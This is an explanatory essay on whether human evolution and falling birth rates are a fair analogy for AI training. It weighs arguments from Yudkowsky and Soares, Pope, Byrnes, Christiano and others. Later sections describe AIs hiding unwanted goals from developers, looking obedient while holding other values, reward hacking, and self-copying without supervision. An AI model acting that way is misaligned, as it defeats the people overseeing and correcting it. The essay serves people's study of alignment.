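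Children without DNA may also not be a failure by evolution's standard. One of Grace's readers pointed out that every gene that selection favored was made of DNA, so the historical record fits the goals "spread DNA" and "spread whatever carries inherited traits" equally well. The treated children would fail at the first goal but might succeed at the second, if the new machinery passes on their parents' traits. The reader thought there was no right answer about which goal to apply to the new case.

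The page's last prediction is that if AIs care about kindness the way humans care about genetic fitness, they will eventually invent things that depart from kindness as birth control and DNA-free children depart from fitness. Soares treats this claim as separate from, and more controversial than, his claim that humans are not fitness maximizers. A person can accept everything he says about scenery and sperm banks and still doubt the prediction about AI.

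### Grace's defense of humanity

Grace grants that people do not spread their genes especially well but denies that this was ever the goal. She argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favors whatever tends to exist, including genes that copy themselves, memorable ideas, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By this standard humans may do astonishingly well, since they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, even though their urges evolved in a world that no longer exists. She allows for a large chance that they will destroy themselves instead.

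Grace's critics reply that she has replaced the fitness of individuals with the survival of the group, which selection among genes does not reliably protect. Another reader thinks most individuals fail to meet even her standard. Many people want to leave something lasting behind, such as children, music or a mausoleum, but this is usually one wish among many and seldom the strongest.

Grace's standard is also easy to meet. Staying alive and gaining territory help with almost any aim, so a species that had lost every drive selection gave it would still have reason to do both. Her argument gives good reason to doubt that intelligence leads a species to die out through indifference to its own survival, but it doesn't show that humans have stayed loyal to what selection favored.

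### Selection is still running

Birth control has not ended natural selection in humans, because people still differ in how many children they have, partly for genetic reasons. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* reports that studies of hundreds of thousands of people born from the 1950s to the 1970s have linked dozens of places in the genome to the number of children a person has.

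Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, looked for selection in 409,629 British people of European ancestry. They used 33 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children, in two successive generations. One explanation is that people who could earn high wages give up more income when they take time away from work to raise a child. The pattern reversed among older parents, so the direction of selection depends on when people have children.

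Reproductive behavior can change in the opposite direction from what selection favors. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favors women who have children early, yet by the end of the twentieth century women in Europe and the United States were having their first child much later. Culture can change within a generation, much faster than selection acts.

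Selection on family size is also weak when most of the variation has causes other than genetic differences. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genetic differences account for only about 15% of the variation in fertility. *Population decline* adds that small families and fertility treatment remove the advantage of being physically able to have many children. A very fertile couple may choose to have none, and a couple who could not conceive naturally may have three with medical help. Any remaining selection would then act more on what people want and when they start having children, and less on their physical fertility.

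Some researchers expect the inheritance of fertility to raise birth rates again. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that UN forecasts go wrong by ignoring it. The economist Robin Hanson describes one such model in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias. In that model, world fertility starts rising around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance.

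A simple calculation shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group whose women average 4 children, while everyone else averages 1.4. If all the children survive, stay in the group and marry within it, the ratio of members to non-members changes each generation as follows:

next ratio = current ratio × (4 ÷ 1.4) ≈ current ratio × 2.86

The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to grow 99-fold for the group to make up half the population. That takes ln 99 ÷ ln 2.86, or about 4.4 generations, roughly 130 years at 30 years per generation.

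The result depends heavily on children staying in the group. If a fifth of each generation leaves and adopts the majority's family size, the group needs about 6.3 generations to reach half the population. If half of each generation leaves, it never reaches that share. Each couple has four children and two of them stay, so the group stops growing, and its share rises only because everyone else is declining. After four generations it is still below 4% of the population, and it eventually levels off at about 23%.

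Its members also have to keep having an average of four children. If nobody leaves but the average falls by half a child each generation until it matches the majority's 1.4, the group's share of the population levels off at about 30%. Falls like this are common. In 1994, four in ten countries and territories had fertility of 4 or more, and the United Nations reports that a third of those are now below 2.1.

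People from larger families tend to have more children themselves, but only slightly more. In developed countries, each additional sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. At that rate, if people with one sibling averaged 1.4 children, those with three would average about 1.5.

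Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, conclude that inheritance of fertility cannot guarantee a population recovery when it is this imperfect and fertility is low. Arenberg's summary, *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long term population growth* (2022), adds that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest. The economist Tom Vogl finds that large families make up a growing share of the population as fertility nears replacement, which counteracts the decline. The two findings are compatible because this effect can be too weak to reverse the decline.

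Hanson doubts the hopeful forecasts because he sees no sign that selection for larger families rescued ancient Greece or Rome during centuries of decline. The comparison is loose, since there are no good birth records for either. But it fits the calculation, in which a high-fertility group takes over only if its children stay in the group and keep its customs for several generations. If a group manages that today, religion and upbringing will probably matter at least as much as genes.

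## What in the human story corresponds to a training objective

Falling birth rates are evidence about AI only if reproduction had the same role in human history that a training objective has for a neural network. There are other candidates for that role. People learn what to want partly from pleasure and pain, and partly from the adults who raise them. Some writers prefer to compare AI developers with animal breeders, who decide which traits they want.

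Two facts about AI training help in judging the candidates. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters, so the objective directly shapes the system that ends up with values. Developers can also think ahead, test a system, look inside it to some extent, and train it again if they dislike the result.

| | Fitness | Innate drives | Taught norms | Breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place of the developer | Natural selection | Evolution, or an imagined designer | Parents and society | A breeder |
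| In place of the objective | Inclusive fitness | Pleasure, pain and social feeling | Norms that adults approve of | Traits the breeder wants |
| In place of training | Selection over many generations | One person's learning over a lifetime | Upbringing | Chosen matings over many generations |
| In place of the trained system | The human species | An adult's mind | An adult member of the society | A breed of dog |
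| What to expect of AI | It drops the objective once it is capable enough | It values things that brought reward, but not reward itself | It keeps most of the norms it learned | It has the chosen traits, plus some that nobody checked |
| Does the objective act directly on what ends up with values? | No, it acts on genes | Yes | Partly, by way of the child's drives | No, it acts on genes |
| Can the trainer foresee, inspect and retrain? | No | Evolution could not, but a designer could | Foresees well, inspects little, retrains for some years | Foresees partly, inspects behavior, can breed again |

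### Fitness as the objective

The left-turn reading treats natural selection as the trainer. Zack M. Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) presents the dispute over this comparison as a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that AI developers are not really engineers, because they improve a general search method and leave the detailed design to gradient descent. Like Yudkowsky, he relies on human evolution as the only precedent. Parents' love for their children once served fitness fairly well. It serves fitness less reliably in an industrial society, and would stop serving it at all if people could upload their minds to computers. Doomimir expects the goals of the first superintelligent AI to have just as little to do with its training score.

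Simplicia agrees that training a system on a score does not make it want the score, but she thinks developers still have some control over what it wants. Her main reason is that natural selection gave very little feedback. When an early human died childless, some genes became rarer, but nothing showed which of that person's choices had been the mistake. Any drives that happened to work in that environment were good enough. Developers can supply billions of examples of the right output for a given input, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

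As evidence, Simplicia cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers examined its inner workings and found that it had learned a genuine method of modular addition. Doomimir accepts that the shortest program that gets every such sum right up to some enormous number would probably get larger sums right too. But he doubts that this helps predict what a system trained to behave well will want. He also thinks that very few of the goals an AI could have would lead to a good future. If a good future depends on getting 100 yes-or-no details of an AI's goals right, only about one set of goals in 10^30 will do, and teaching the AI to act more like a person might settle only a few of those details. Simplicia suspects that many near misses would be good enough. Nobody has measured what fraction of possible goals would be good enough,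 so both are relying on intuition here.

Simplicia also claims that aliens who watched early humans could have predicted that their descendants would pursue sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees, but thinks the same aliens would predict that language models care about things humans have no words for. Even so, one large difference is that developers can try to make predictions, while natural selection could not make any.

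Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list further differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page in the online supplement to their book. The most important is how much information each process can store. Natural selection could store information only in the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion letters of DNA, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network, and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome.

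Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to argue that human kindness will probably not recur in AI. Early humans did better if they looked friendly, and genes that made them actually friendly were a simple way to produce that look. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think training AIs in simulated tribes would help, because even a second run of evolution, starting from jellyfish, would almost certainly turn out differently. Most animals never developed humanlike friendship, and male lions routinely kill other males' cubs.

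But the narrow genome also weakens their use of human evolution as a warning. If it explains why people became honest, it may also explain why they came to want food and sex rather than fitness. Wanting fitness requires a concept of fitness, which would take a great deal of DNA to encode. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, adds that no early human could have learned the concept from experience. Selection can only favor traits that vary, and nobody wanted fitness for its own sake even slightly more than anyone else did. Pope concludes that evolution could never have produced people who pursued fitness.

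AI developers do not face that obstacle. Language models learn from text what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so training can build on those ideas. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a model can understand an idea without caring about it, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. AI training therefore lacks one cause of the human outcome, but other causes may lead to the same result.

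The fitness comparison is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection acted on genes rather than minds, and it could not foresee, inspect or retrain anything. People who use the comparison also disagree about what it predicts, and Cannell counts eight billion humans as a success. The comparison is still enough to refute the assumption that an AI will want whatever its training rewarded.

### Innate drives as the objective

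Pope's alternative starts from what evolution built, which was a way of learning and a set of innate drives rather than values themselves. Each person's values then grew out of these and that person's experiences. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, describes the drives in his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* as the brain's reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In AI, a reward function is the rule that scores a system's actions when it learns by trial and error.

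On this view, a genome corresponds to the code that sets up a training run, and a lifetime's learning to the run itself. In Byrnes's example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the human genome is like the code for building and training the program, and an adult is like the trained program. Evolution is at most like an automated search for better values of a few settings in that code.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that early and modern humans are separate training runs, with similar starting code but different data. Modern humans start again as babies and learn from a different environment than early humans did. Pope is objecting to the usual story, in which evolution trained humans on the African savanna and they then behaved differently in the modern world. He points out that no human ever moved from one environment to the other.

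*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) applies this to ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's favorite examples. Selection favored people whose brains rewarded them for eating sugar, fat and salt. When a child today eats ice cream, those reward circuits respond and the child wants more. This is unsurprising, because the child learned to like something that brought rewards. Ancient and modern people are like two systems trained on different data, which usually differ more than a single system does when it moves between two settings. Comparing them therefore exaggerates how far a single AI should be expected to drift after training.

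Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, partly because many reward functions are learned from data, and developers don't know exactly what those functions reward. One reader thought this admission conceded too much, because the brain has no part that detects that ice cream is bad for it and cancels the reward. It is also unclear, on this view, how anyone would train an AI's reward system to do the equivalent for actions that nobody had foreseen.

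Some people also faced new circumstances as adults. Millions of American women who had grown up before the contraceptive pill were taking it within a few years of its approval in 1960. They are a much closer match than children for a trained system in a new setting. But many of them had already wanted fewer children or longer gaps between births, so their use of the pill was consistent with their earlier wishes. This fits Pope's view that greater power does not by itself make a person's values unrecognizable. He argues that someone who has always loved dogs would be very unlikely to use immense power to eliminate them, although many people might ruin themselves by carelessly altering their own minds.

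People do not simply pursue reward. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but kill a family member they love. Most people would refuse to press it, because they care about the relative rather than the activity in their own brains. An AI might likewise care about its users, or about something else that happened to go along with a high score, rather than the score itself. Even an AI that did want exactly what its reward function rewards could disappoint its developers if they had designed the function badly.

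Pope also says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective left out human values, let it do billions of times as much learning as the process that made it, and then leave it completely unsupervised. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, and says other car companies would have nothing to learn from it. One reader suggested that an AI that reasons at great length about hard problems already comes close to meeting these conditions. Such a system does a lot of thinking between parameter updates, and it would come closer if developers stopped checking its results. But developers can still check them, and they still choose what to reward.

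In 2022, Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight and evolution only about 4% in his thinking about how values arise from an outer process. The rest went to other evidence, including experiments on AI, which he later weighted much more heavily. One reason he favored human learning was the number of human lives, though nearly all of them began with similar brains and drives. Still, lifetime learning directly shapes the mind that ends up with values, whereas natural selection shaped it only indirectly. The comparison with AI training is weaker on control, because nobody could change a person's drives after seeing how the person turned out.

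### Ev, a designer who leaves

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, but he thinks much of the left-turn reading holds without that comparison. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) argues this through a story. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have about as much inclusive fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, then chooses their innate drives. She doesn't want them to get hurt, so she adds injury sensors and makes pain unpleasant. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts sweetness detectors on the tongue and makes the taste rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tries out groups of humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

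Ev returns in 2025. People still like sweet things and sex and avoid pain, so in one sense her design has held up. But some of them care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others dislike parts of her design and have changed them, taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or hormones to prevent pregnancy. She gave them a taste for novelty so they would explore the land around them, and they now explore imaginary landscapes in video games.

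Byrnes observes that many of these surprises, including ice cream, social media and fentanyl, trigger innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did. AI researchers call similar behavior reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Individuals often resist it, and Byrnes himself has no wish to take cocaine, but he thinks cultures drift toward it as their technology improves. Social drives have so far been harder to exploit because friendship and love still mostly involve other people, though he worries that AI companions could change that.

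Ev had succeeded in Africa without making anyone want fitness. This mattered little while people had few options, but more as they gained the power to remake their surroundings. They created their own distribution shift by coming up with new ideas, keeping the ones that worked and building on them. As Yudkowsky's argument would predict, experiments corrected their beliefs but not their desires. Byrnes expects the same problem with AIs that can keep making discoveries without human help, because each discovery gives them options their designers never considered.

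Unlike the left-turn reading, Byrnes's story does not conclude that humans failed. If people someday replaced their DNA with some other molecule, Ev, who designed humans in the story, might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. Byrnes calls questions about her reaction stupid, since Ev is fictional and many different goals would have led her to design the same humans. But he keeps the point that humans surprised her. This makes his warning harder to dismiss in one respect, because Ev, unlike natural selection, could think ahead and test her work. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste the time.

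Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, which made it easy for things to go wrong. Developers can watch their systems, and Byrnes accepts that this makes a big difference. He has less faith in testing before release, since he can't predict what humanity will be like in the distant future from all the human behavior he has seen. Supervision works better, as long as people can follow what the AI is doing. Optimists add that people have preferences even about things they don't know how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one, and an AI could learn that preference from him. He answers that the preference also has to survive as the AI repeatedly gains new ideas and options, including new ideas about itself.

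One reader replied that developers tell AIs much more about what they want than Ev told humans. Language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments, books of philosophy, and written rules of conduct. The reader also expected each generation of models to be only slightly more capable than the last, which would give developers time to fix what was missing. Byrnes objected that success with earlier models cannot show what will happen once AIs learn on their own without limit.

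If Ev had come back every 25 years, she would have made about 4,000 visits, and most of the inventions that surprised her would have appeared only during the last ten or so. She would have had a chance to adjust the drives before things went much further, but she would first have received thousands of mostly reassuring reports. The story therefore supports close supervision more than despair, if the supervisor can still make changes when the surprises begin.

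### Norms that parents and society teach

The view that human values kept pace with power depends on a different comparison, in which parents, teachers and the wider society correspond to developers, and upbringing corresponds to training. Pope considers raising children an important parallel to training AI, and he notes that few parents raise children the way a computer security expert defends against an attacker.

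One reader answered him by citing an older argument from Yudkowsky's essay *The Detached Lever Fallacy*, about people who take a lever from a machine and expect it to work on its own. Children could end up with many different values, and they are born with a strategy for learning values from their surroundings, including from how their parents treat them. A parent's kindness affects a child because of that strategy. The same kindness would do nothing for a crocodile, and nobody can assume it would work on a neural network.

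Even for children, the training objective is hard to identify. One of Pope's readers asked what human learning aims at, and suggested that people's values come from an environment that earlier people had shaped. Parents supply only part of that environment. The rest comes from friends, schools, laws and advertisers, which often reward different things. A developer has more control over what a network learns from than parents have over what a child learns from, at least until the network is released.

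Parents can often guess what a punishment or a bedtime story will do, because they were once children and have the same kind of brain. But they can't look inside a child's head, and although they have years to correct their mistakes, they can't start the childhood over. AI developers can record every parameter, copy the model and run the training again, but they can't draw on any experience of being the kind of thing they are training.

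Several kinds of mind can behave well on the same tests, so a parent or developer who sees only the results cannot tell them apart. A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, compared AI systems to children who learn to look obedient while developing quite different values, which show after they leave home. The staff member did not mean that present AI systems are deliberately pretending.

Language models learn from much of the same material as people, since their training data consist largely of human writing. Pope expects this to make them more like humans than their different construction would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training to being shut in a box and having to predict the conversation of extremely alien creatures. The predictor would learn a lot about the creatures without becoming one of them. The disagreement is about whether human writing can have the same effect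 on a network as on a child, who already has drives that make other people's approval matter.

Byrnes suggests that developers could make the comparison fit better by trying to give AIs human-like social and moral drives, and then accepting whatever the AIs came to value after learning and reflection. People already do something similar with their descendants. Most are willing to leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose. Byrnes doesn't think current training leads to such AIs by default. The plan also gives up part of what alignment usually means, because developers would trust the process instead of specifying the result.

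The history of human norms shows what teaching can do for learners already disposed to learn from their teachers, so it is little evidence about an AI that lacks something like these drives. Teaching resembles training more closely in foresight than in directness, because a taught norm has to work through drives the teacher did not choose.

### Breeding for a purpose

The most obvious difference between natural selection and AI training is that natural selection has no purpose. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and proposes animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have stayed that way across the whole range of present human behavior. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding program carefully, it might keep working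 until they were far more capable than people today.

Dogs are the best evidence for this. They have lived with humans for more than ten thousand years, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves do. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would stay roughly loyal when they became smarter than their owners. But a dog's idea of a good future might differ from a human's, and superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who had more time to play.

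Breeding has also produced results that breeders didn't want. When researchers selected for small insect populations, hoping the insects would breed less, they got insects that ate larvae. When farmers chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbors less productive. Davis has Simplicia answer that such results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. Her answer fits the hens well, because a hen can come out ahead of her neighbors by laying more eggs or by making them lay fewer, and the farmers had rewarded both. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole groups of caged hens by their combined results, and deaths fell sharply while egg production rose.

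The MIRI staff member gave a harder case. Tigers are bright orange even though they hide in green vegetation. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so tigers faced no selection pressure from them to be green. The worry is that developers likewise can't see some features of their systems, and that training leaves those features free to become anything. Dog breeders have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They bred pugs for flat faces and also got breathing trouble. But breeders started with a familiar animal, which limited how strange the result could be, and an untrained network provides no such limit.

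But breeders have much cruder tools than developers. They must wait for useful variation to appear, and they influence an animal's mind only through its genes. Developers routinely train networks to write fluent English, which nobody could breed a dog to speak. Gradient descent changes a network more directly, so in that respect it is more like learning within one lifetime. Its advantage over human learning, which breeding shares, is that someone chooses what to reward. Developers can choose not to reward cruelty or cheating, insofar as they can recognize it, while parents have to work against innate drives that sometimes make such behavior feel good. A designer like Ev, who chooses the drives but keeps watching and revising them, is therefore closer to AI training than any of the four comparisons alone.

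The dog example leaves out one part of the left-turn reading, the trained system's gain in power. Dogs still live in homes that humans control, and they have few ways to get what they want except through their owners. A very capable AI might have many other ways. One LessWrong reader argued that no test can cover that gain in power. An army could test a general's loyalty by handing over one battalion at a time, but this would not reveal what the general would do with the whole army. Telling someone that they had become emperor of the galaxy would not work either, because they would not believe it. This objection applies to every comparison with a trainer who inspects behavior, and it is the best reason to want tools for inspecting a system's internals.

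The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between developers will subject AIs to natural selection, and that the survivors will be selfish and eager for power. He used three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, some must leave more successors because of their differences, and the differences must be inherited. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development may well meet these conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has often produced meek and obedient animals. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, but when someone guides it, the result depends on what they want.

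Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so cats are only partly domesticated. AI systems met this definition when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which models to build, copy and release, and a model such as GPT-4 did not compete in the wild to produce its own successor. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Breeders have made some dogs vicious on purpose, and an army could do the same with weapons that use AI.

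Unlike a dog being bred, an AI might work out what its developers are looking for and hide traits that would lead them to reject it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selfishness building up gradually over many generations of AI. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because a system with almost any goal that its developers would want to remove has a reason to conceal it, and the goal could have come from a mistake in training. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they do not involve natural selection.

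They do share one of Hendrycks's fears. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own become feral, and AIs could do something similar if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. The copies might then compete for money and computing time, and the ones best at surviving and spreading would become common whether or not anyone wanted them. Natural selection would be a good comparison in that case, because nobody would be choosing the traits, though a sufficiently intelligent AI might plan its own development instead.

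## How skills and norms are passed on and corrected

Breeders and AI developers can remove a trait they dislike if they notice it in time. Natural selection removes traits very slowly, because it works only through differences in how many descendants people leave. Human culture changes much faster and has given people new skills and norms. Writers on AI disagree about whether norms are corrected as much as skills are.

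### Why selection could not keep up

Suppose a gene makes its carriers want more children, so that they raise 10% more than other people do, and children always match their parents in whether they carry it. If 1% of people carry the gene when contraception becomes common, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow 99-fold before half the population carries it. That takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 generations, which is more than 1,400 years at 30 years per generation. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for a little over two generations, long enough for the gene to go from 1% of the population to about 1.2%.

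Selection also can't correct people's behavior during their lifetimes. A young woman who decides to become a nun may leave no descendants, but the process that shaped her drives won't change her mind.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope uses this difference in speed to explain the human leap. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, so only its genes carry improvements forward. Humans pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

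2 updates × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope then assumes that only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture. That leaves about 126,000 cultural updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection. He rounds this and concludes that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes.

One in 10,000 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If only one part in a million survived, culture would still be more than 1,000 times faster. Counting a whole generation of selection as a single update is more questionable. Pope thinks a brain update is probably more informative than a generation of selection, but selection acts on many genes at once across a whole population. Even if a generation of selection were equivalent to 1,000 brain updates, culture would be more than 100 times faster. World fertility has more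 than halved since the 1960s, which is far too fast for genes to explain.

Pope's main point is that AI training has no waste to eliminate comparable to evolution's. Brains did an enormous amount of learning, and nearly all of it was lost at death. Progress sped up sharply once people found a way to save some of it. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of tiny ones. They start each new model from scratch, but each has typically used far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing all that work perfectly would add about 11%, far less than a billionfold gain.

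### Objections to the speed calculation

One critic objects that animals pass on more than their genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey perform it, which may help with imitation. If preserving what the last generation learned was so valuable, and animals had the means to do it, it is odd that evolution didn't exploit the benefit much sooner. The critic suspects that something else changed first. Culture may have been a second search process that ran across many brains at once and found fire, language and trade by chance.

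A reader replied that a beaver may inherit a dam but not a better way of building dams, and that imitation teaches how to do something but not why it works. Pope's claim therefore holds in a weaker form: other animals do pass on learning, but they seldom improve it from one generation to the next.

This correction makes the calculation less useful, because the calculation counts how much learning survives, not how much of it is an improvement. *Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago. If saved learning by itself made culture 100,000 times faster than genes, it is hard to see why technology changed so little for the first 96% of the species' history. Part of the reason may be that people lived in small, scattered groups that kept losing skills. Nobody understands the start of the human leap well enough to say that one mechanism explains all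 of it.

The leap's value as evidence about AI depends on how well Pope's mechanism explains it. He argues that if cultural transmission made the leap practically certain, it would have happened whether or not intelligent systems generally tend to leap, so it is not evidence that they do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He writes that it would be crazy not to feel reassured if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, so the actual history must be at least somewhat worrying.

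Made-up numbers show how far apart they are. Suppose a general tendency would have made the human leap certain, and there is a 50% chance that Pope's mechanism would have been enough without it. The leap is then twice as likely with the tendency as without it, so someone who had given the tendency a 20% chance should raise that to 33%. Only someone who is sure that Pope's mechanism would have been enough should stay at 20%.

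His claim that AI has no similar waste is also open to doubt. The critic of his account of animals pointed out that a user could explain something new to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the explanation would be lost in the next chat, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Some products now save notes between chats, and developers can train new models on records of what earlier ones did, so some of that learning is kept. But a model that learned permanently from all its conversations might still improve a great deal.

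Pope accepts that AI progress could also become very fast if AIs did AI research or sought out their own new training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. Mowshowitz replies that humans did much the same things when they worked out how to teach one another and prepared lessons for their children. If many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's job at the speed of software, he expects vastly superhuman AI within years at most, whereas the industrial era lasted centuries and the agricultural era millennia. Pope answers that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail, which fast progress alone doesn't cause.

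An early form of the second route, a training method called Constitutional AI, already existed when Pope wrote. In this method, a language model rewrites text and is then trained on the rewritten version. This differs greatly from Mowshowitz's scenario because people still designed the method and ran the training.

### Why beliefs improve more reliably than values

Faster progress would be less worrying if values improved along with skills. Yudkowsky thinks they will not, because wrong values don't lead to failed predictions the way false beliefs do. He adds that good thinking has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere, and he sees no comparable core of alignment for training to find.

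*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the difference with two flawed models. The first has picked up a habit of expecting the answer to any logarithm problem to start with the digit 2. When it designs a bridge, its simulation of the bridge in a storm goes wrong. The model traces the error to this habit and stops relying on it, without help from its trainers.

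The second model learned from people who rewarded both flattery and kindness, and it now has the goal of making its users depend on it. It may notice this goal, but the goal doesn't make any simulation fail. Whether the model tries to change depends on its other goals, and it might decide to give up either flattery or kindness.

People show the same pattern. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but hurts their performance on a math test, so students learn to calm down. Yet few people see enjoying sex with a condom as a malfunction they ought to fix.

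The essay also argues that developers can be careless about teaching skills but not about teaching values. A model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still learn something useful, but a mistake in teaching values may teach a different value. Good values can also lower a model's score, for example if a kind model questions whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time.

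Byrnes explains why this difference grows over time. He identifies three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. When scientists find a mistake, they take it out of the textbooks, so the next generation starts from a better position. Byrnes thinks Pope's account covers sharing ideas but leaves out selecting and building on them.

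Each idea people keep also gives their old desires something new to act on. A taste for sweetness led people to honey, then to refined sugar and eventually to ice cream. Engineers had to correct many mistakes to build a working freezer, because a bad design left the food warm, but nobody had to check whether the taste for sweetness still kept people healthy. This is how Byrnes's imaginary designer of humans could succeed in Africa and be astonished by the results 100,000 years later.

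In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models lacked the full set of ingredients, because they could discard bad ideas and build on good ones only within a conversation or through further training. AI systems have improved since. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Writing such proofs takes some ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, though mathematics is a favorable case because a proof either works or doesn't.

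This kind of progress is harder when answers can't be tested. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says moral philosophy and economics have barely advanced in fifty years because of this. He thinks the cynic exaggerates, because people can judge whether ideas fit together even without a test. But if the cynic is even partly right, AI will improve fastest at subjects like programming and mathematics, and more slowly at working out what is good.

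### How people correct one another's values

Yudkowsky's contrast is too sharp in one respect, because other people are part of the world, and they often respond to a bad value as quickly as a bridge fails from bad arithmetic. For example, if someone sees nothing wrong with stealing, their neighbors will soon object.

People pass on norms and skills through the same teaching. A child who learns to fish from a parent also learns how much of the catch to share and whose water to stay out of. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope said that people tell each other which preferences they want each other to have, and that this affects which parts of their own minds they want to keep. Most people want to remain good in the future, but don't feel the same need to remain better at one programming language than another.

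When teaching fails, people can enforce norms. A trader who cheats customers loses business once word gets around. In an experiment published in 2002 by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, groups of four students could contribute money to a common project. For each unit contributed, each student in the group received 0.4 units, so the group gained but the contributor lost. Contributions fell over time when students had no way to punish those who gave little, and rose when they could pay to fine one another. Laws extend this kind of enforcement to people who have never met.

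But punishment enforces whatever the punishers want. When researchers later repeated the experiment in cities around the world, players in some cities also fined the people who had contributed most. Unlike a false belief about bridges, which causes trouble everywhere, a cruel custom may cause its followers no trouble if everyone around them shares it.

To enforce a norm, people must also be able to see what someone has done and be strong enough to respond. They usually can with neighbors, but often can't with kings, and might not be able to with a very capable AI. If they stop enforcing the norm, no physical or logical constraint will take the place of that enforcement.

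### Whether wants are easier to teach than skills

Some optimists argue the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of human values should extend further than its skills. For example, almost anyone can see that a world without malaria would be better, but few people know how to eradicate the disease.

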